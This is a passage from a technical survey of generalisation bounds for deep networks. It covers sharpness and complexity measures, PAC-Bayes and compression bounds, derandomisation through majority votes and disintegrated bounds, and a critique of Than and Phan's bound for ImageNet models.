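Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspect that earlier measures lost information by combining sharpness and complexity in a fixed formula. They keep the two separate and predict that one network will have a smaller generalisation gap than another only when it is lower on both. If network A has sharpness 2 and complexity 5, and network B has 3 and 7, they predict a smaller gap for A. If B's complexity were 4, they would make no prediction. The contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong.

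The rate depended heavily on the amount of noise used to measure sharpness. For an 18-layer network without batch normalisation, with the norm of the weights as the complexity measure, it was 49.5 per cent when sharpness was measured by curvature at the trained weights and 3.4 per cent when it was measured with noise half as large as each weight. This supports measuring noise tolerance directly, as PAC-Bayes bounds do, instead of estimating it from curvature.

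The most consistent complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples. With the larger noise, its contradiction rate was 2.1 per cent for a mixture of four architectures, compared with 29.9 per cent for the norm of the weights. The rate for output size was 9.4 per cent for a vision transformer, but 31.3 per cent for a wide residual network without batch normalisation, which no pair of measures explained well.

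These rates are encouraging, but they look better than they should because they leave out every pair for which the two numbers disagree. Cheng and colleagues also define the gap using loss rather than error rate. Doubling all of a network's outputs changes none of its predictions but roughly doubles the loss on examples it confidently gets wrong. Output size could therefore predict the gap in loss even among networks with identical error rates.

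Sharpness alone did worse on a language model. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 with three optimisers and a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The largest curvature of the loss did not reliably predict the generalisation gap. Under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, flatter networks tended to have larger generalisation gaps. The learning rate may be partly responsible, because in gradient descent with learning rate η the largest curvature often hovers around 2/η, so it can reflect the learning rate more than generalisation.

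Tuci and colleagues did better with a measure that uses all the curvatures to estimate how many dimensions the weights still move in late in training. They derive a generalisation bound from it, though not a PAC-Bayes one, and report the measure's correlation with the gap rather than a value for the bound. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also reports a strong correlation for a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian.

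### Data, width and labels

The table sets out how the main kinds of bound respond to three changes.

| Kind of bound | More training data | Wider networks | More random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | can rise while the error falls | often moves the wrong way | direction can depend on the learning rate |
| Gaussian, data-free prior | usually falls, but similarly for easy and hard data | mixed results | rises sharply if optimised; simple formulas respond weakly |
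| Gaussian, learned prior | no direct test | divergence stays roughly level | has to rise |
| Compression | cost per example falls | can worsen beyond a certain size | networks become harder to compress |
| Probability of fitting the data | falls at a similar rate to the error | cannot respond | rises steadily |

#### More data

Most of the measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested fell when the training set grew, as they should. The exceptions included some norm-based measures in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had already found norm-based bounds that grow with the training set.

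A bound that falls as the training set grows may still not follow the test error, because dividing by the number of examples lowers almost any measure. Zhang and Louis found that the standard PAC-Bayes measure gave almost the same curve for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test error differed greatly between them and fell at different rates. The bound based on the probability that a random network fits the data ranked the three datasets correctly and reproduced the different rates.

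They make a similar criticism of the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, in which the KL divergence stayed almost constant as the training set grew. This is probably because they fixed the number of trainable dimensions, at 3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10, and that number largely determines the file size. Choosing the number separately for each training set would be a fairer test. Their other finding, that the compressed network's large training error grew with the amount of data, is harder to dismiss.

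#### Wider networks

Width is difficult to test because changing it often has almost no effect on the generalisation gap. Dziugaite and colleagues could use only 328 of 4,000 changes in width, and all the measures had worst-case sign errors close to 1 on these. Leaving out the other changes also removed the cases in which a good measure should barely change. The sign error therefore does not include the failure of a bound that doubles while the test error stays constant.

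Dziugaite and Roy's optimised bounds come close to following the test error as networks grow, since they rose only modestly while the number of weights increased sevenfold. Compression bounds worsened for the largest CIFAR-10 networks but improved for larger language models when the training text grew in proportion to model size.

#### More random labels

A bound with a learned prior has to rise when labels become random, because it is computed from errors on examples not used to choose the prior. Simple PAC-Bayes formulas rise less reliably. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images in two classes, with varying shares of random labels. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the standard measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share increased. With stochastic gradient descent at the same rate, it stayed between 12 and 13. Changing the optimiser therefore changed the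 measure much more than randomising the labels did.

They also tested the effect of scrambling the images instead of the labels. Rearranging the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, because its architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. The test error stayed at about 3 per cent and the bound based on the probability of fitting the data at 14.2 per cent. Shuffling each image's pixels independently raised the error to about 50 per cent and the bound to 53.2 per cent. For ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, even the shared rearrangement raised the error from about 2 to 5 per cent and the bound from 10.1 to 17.0 per cent.

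This bound responded more consistently than any other in the comparison. But it does not account for training, so its value is the same for Adam and stochastic gradient descent, even when one of them produces a better network.

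## Whether the bound concerns the network that was trained

A bound can be low and follow the test error but apply to a different network from the one people use. People usually keep the weights that training produced, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1 per cent applies to a network that redraws all its weights for every image. Such a network can give different answers for the same image, and *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives breast cancer diagnosis as an example where a patient needs one consistent answer. Compression bounds cover a single network, but only after researchers have quantised it or trained it in a small subspace.

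### How an average can hide the centre

Suppose every label is +1, and a predictor with one weight w outputs +1 if |w| is above 0.01 and −1 otherwise. The prior and the posterior are the same Gaussian, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the KL divergence is zero. The randomised predictor is wrong when the weight it draws falls within 0.01 of zero, which happens about 0.8 per cent of the time. With 60,000 examples, kl inversion gives a bound of about 1 per cent on this error rate, but the predictor at the centre of the posterior, w = 0, is wrong on every input.

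The bound is valid, but the centre contributes nothing to the average. The same is true in large networks, where random draws almost never land near the centre. In the earlier example with 101,770 weights and noise of 0.048, a typical draw is about 15 units from the trained weights, while training moved the weights only about 13 units, on the assumption used there.

Leblanc and Germain give an exact formula for the missing information. Let e₀ be the posterior's average error on the inputs that a chosen network h gets right, and e₁ its average error on those that h gets wrong. Then

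R(h) = (R(Q) − e₀)/(e₁ − e₀).

If R(Q) is 5 per cent, e₀ is 1 per cent and e₁ is 60 per cent, the error of h is 6.8 per cent. If e₁ is 21 per cent and the other two values are unchanged, the error of h is 20 per cent. A low average error therefore implies a low error for h only if the noisy networks make most of the mistakes h makes.

This is hard to verify from the training set. Leblanc and Germain derive a PAC-Bayes bound for e₁, but it holds only for an h chosen before seeing the data. It also relies on the training examples that h gets wrong, and a network that fits its training data perfectly has no such examples.

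### Margins, votes and averaged networks

One way to derandomise a bound, used in the spectral-margin bound, is to require margins large enough that the noise in the weights doesn't change the network's predictions. This must also hold on unseen inputs, so the proof uses worst-case limits on how much the noise can change the outputs, which made that bound vacuous.

The error of a majority vote can be bounded without a margin. The vote outputs the label that most networks drawn from the posterior choose, so it can be wrong only on inputs where networks with at least half of the posterior probability are wrong. Therefore e₁ is at least ½, and the formula limits the vote's error to twice the average error. For Dziugaite and Roy's network, the bound on the vote would be 32.2 per cent, and each prediction would require running many networks.

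For a linear classifier with a Gaussian posterior, the vote and the centre always agree because the noise is symmetric. In a neural network they can disagree, as in the one-weight example, where the vote is always right and the centre always wrong. Bernstein (2023), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, shows that a single network can approximate the vote if both its width and its suitably normalised margin tend to infinity. This is a reason to prefer wide networks with large margins, but it does not provide a guarantee for a network of ordinary size.

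The factor of two can be smaller when the voters have unequal weights. If three voters have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the vote is wrong only when the first voter is wrong. The voters who are wrong then hold at least 0.6 of the weight, so the factor falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Leblanc and Germain compute the best such factor and then adjust the weights to improve it. Their bound was at least as good as the alternatives on each of 12 classification tasks.

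The adjustments sometimes made the vote less accurate. For votes among 200 decision trees on MNIST, Leblanc and Germain's lowest bound was 23.6 per cent, for a vote with a test error of 22.6 per cent. The plain factor of two gave a bound of 26.9 per cent, for a vote with a test error of 8.0 per cent. The adjustments push weight towards a few voters, which makes the vote easier to certify but loses much of the benefit of voting. Leblanc and Germain leave neural networks to future work.

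In 2022, Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj avoided running many networks by choosing an architecture whose average is itself an ordinary network. Take a hidden unit that outputs the sign of w·x, and draw w from a Gaussian with centre u and standard deviation s. Its average output is

erf(u·x/(√2·s·‖x‖)),

where erf is a smooth S-shaped function. If the output layer is linear, averaging over all the hidden units gives a network with fixed weights and erf units. The proof still needs a margin, because the error of an averaged output is not the average of the errors. The resulting bounds were non-vacuous on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. However, they cover only one hidden layer and particular activation functions. In a deeper network, later layers transform the random signs nonlinearly, so the average no longer has such a simple form.

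### Keeping a single draw

Disintegrated bounds take a different approach. The analyst draws one network from the posterior and keeps it for every prediction. The guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw. In the version that Rivasplata and colleagues proved, the kl form becomes

kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (log(q(h)/p(h)) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

The KL divergence is the average of log(q(h)/p(h)) over the posterior, whereas this bound uses the log ratio for the single network drawn. For two Gaussians of equal width with a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, that log ratio has a standard deviation of about 45 nats, so replacing the average with a single draw adds little to the bound.

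The variation matters more when the bound is the training objective. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sampled value with the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far the posterior is from the prior. For Gaussians of equal width, the version it uses is exactly twice the KL divergence, and the confidence term grows by about 8 nats at δ = 0.05. With 60,000 examples, no training errors and a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, these changes raise the bound from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent.

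Training can more than make up for this. In one of their experiments with learned priors, minimising the sampled version gave a bound of about 25 per cent, while minimising the Rényi version gave about 1 per cent. The sampled version's bound fell to about 2 per cent with a much smaller learning rate, which kept the posterior close to the prior.

Unlike an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, which holds for all posteriors at once, a disintegrated bound holds only for the posterior that a fixed algorithm produces. An analyst who draws ten networks and keeps the best must also divide δ by ten. The network that the bound covers is still a noisy copy of the trained one. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) applies the idea to votes, bounding the error of a single vote drawn from a distribution over voting weights.

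### Gradient descent from a random start

Training already involves a random draw, because the starting weights are chosen at random. Eugenio Clerico, Tyler Farghly and colleagues used this in work published in 2025 to obtain disintegrated bounds without adding noise after training. The prior is the distribution of the starting weights, and the posterior is the distribution that training turns it into, so the trained network is a draw from the posterior.

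The method needs the posterior's density at the final weights. In the simplest case, training follows the gradient continuously. The logarithm of the density along the path then grows at a rate equal to the total curvature, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and training takes them from w₀ to w, then

log(q(w)/p(w)) = (‖w‖² − ‖w₀‖²)/(2σ²) + (total curvature, added up over training time).

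Flat directions add nothing to the last term. In a direction with positive curvature, runs from different starting points move closer together, which concentrates the posterior. If the total curvature stays at 10 for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the last term is about 10,000 nats. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, the bound is then about 15 per cent, even if the norm of the weights has not changed.

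This is the most direct of these methods, because it covers the output of ordinary training. Its main disadvantage is that the penalty in the bound accumulates along the whole training path. If the curvature stays positive after the network has fitted its data, further training loosens the bound even when the weights hardly move. Tracking the curvature throughout training also takes a lot of computation for a large network.

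### A bound for unmodified networks

Than and Phan proposed a bound that needs neither noise nor compression, and applied it to 32 PyTorch networks pretrained on ImageNet, with between 8 million and 645 million weights. All the reported bounds are non-vacuous, which would be a major advance if they were valid.

The method divides the space of images into K cells. Than and Phan chose 200 random points in this space and assigned each of the 1,281,167 training images to the nearest one. If cell i contains nᵢ images and T cells are not empty, the bound on the gap is approximately

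√(log(1/δ₁)·[½·Σ(nᵢ/n)² + √(2·log(2K/δ₂)/n)]) + 2.4·√(T·log(4K/δ₂)/n).

With δ₁ = 0.04 and δ₂ = 0.01, the stated confidence is 95 per cent. Using more cells reduces the sum of squares but increases the last term. With 200 equally full cells, the gap would be about 25.5 percentage points. The actual cells were unevenly filled, and the average gap was 36.7 points, or 33.0 after a search for better settings.

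This bound comes from work on algorithmic robustness, which assumes that a network's loss changes little within each cell. It has no prior, posterior or KL divergence, so it is not a PAC-Bayes bound. Than and Phan drop the robustness assumption and require only that the training examples be independent draws from one source. They state that the network may have been trained on those same examples.

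The table compares their best bounds with held-out bounds calculated from the published errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Training error | Validation error | Than and Phan's bound | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.2 | 30.2 | 54.3 | 30.8 |
| ResNet-152, second version | 5.2 | 17.7 | 38.2 | 18.3 |
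| RegNet, 645 million weights, fully fine-tuned | 5.6 | 11.8 | 38.6 | 12.3 |
| Vision transformer, only last layer fine-tuned | 11.0 | 14.9 | 44.0 | 15.4 |
| The same transformer, trained on ImageNet alone | 3.5 | 20.3 | 36.5 | 20.9 |

The held-out bounds assume that nobody used the validation images to choose the networks. Allowing for a choice among all 32 networks would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the bounds, but developers have probably made many more than 32 comparisons.

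Than and Phan's bound adds the same 33.0 points to every network's training error, so it ranks the two transformers in the wrong order. Than and Phan acknowledge that the added term depends little on the network, and they propose a second bound that measures how the loss changes when noise is added to the images. The main part of this second bound ranged from 58 to 143 per cent for the 14 networks they tested. Adding the 36.7 points they left out brings all but one above 100 per cent.

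#### Why the bound fails for trained networks

The random-label test that refuted Vashishtha's bound also applies to Than and Phan's. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random ImageNet labels and got a training error of 4.8 per cent and a test error of 99.9 per cent. Than and Phan's cells also ignore the labels, so with the better settings their formula would guarantee this network an error of at most about 38 per cent. The guarantee is supposed to hold with 95 per cent confidence, so it should not fail whenever a network memorises random labels.

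The gap has two sources. The share of training images in each cell may differ from the cell's true probability, and the training error within a cell may differ from the error on new images in that cell. The proof handles the first source correctly but makes a mistake with the second. It fixes the trained network and then treats the training examples in each cell as fresh, independent draws. Training selected the network to fit those examples, so they are no longer typical once the network is known. For example, a network that has memorised a cell's random labels makes no errors on the training images in that cell but is almost always wrong on new ones.

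The proof works only for a network chosen without looking at the training examples, so the bound is invalid for a trained network. It is also unnecessary for an independently chosen one, because Hoeffding's inequality already limits the gap to about 0.1 percentage points, some 300 times less than the bound allows.

### Whether a guarantee for a neighbour explains the original

Than and Phan object that a bound for an altered network need not hold for the original. They point out, for example, that a language model quantised to 2 bits per weight can be much worse than the unquantised one. This objection does not depend on their own proof.

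The best argument that a bound on a modified network is relevant to the original is that the modification adds no knowledge of the task. If an analyst quantises a trained network without further training and it still classifies images well, the original weights must already have contained a simple rule that works. Similarly, a network that stays accurate under large random changes to its weights cannot depend on their being finely tuned. On this view, the modification isolates the part of the original network that generalises, much as setting the noise weights to zero did in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example.

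But the modification may also remove something that the original network contains. For example, a good network could have an added mechanism that recognises the training images and gives every other image the wrong label. Compression might delete this mechanism without changing any training predictions. The low bound would then be correct for the compressed network, but the original would misclassify almost every new image. The bound and the training data alone cannot rule this out.

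The gap between the two networks can still be measured without labels. The original's error is at most the modified network's error plus the share of new inputs on which the two disagree. With 10,000 fresh unlabelled images, Hoeffding's inequality estimates that share to within 1.2 percentage points at δ = 0.05. If Dziugaite and Roy's trained network disagreed with its randomised version on 3 per cent of such images, its own error bound would be about 20.3 per cent, and the failure probabilities of the two bounds would add. Unlabelled images are often easy to obtain, but they must come from outside the training set, and labelled images of the same kind would give a much tighter held-out bound.

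Even close agreement would explain only the performance the two networks share. For example, a bound for GPT-2 trained with SubLoRA cannot explain why the ordinary model's loss on new text is about 6 bits per token lower.
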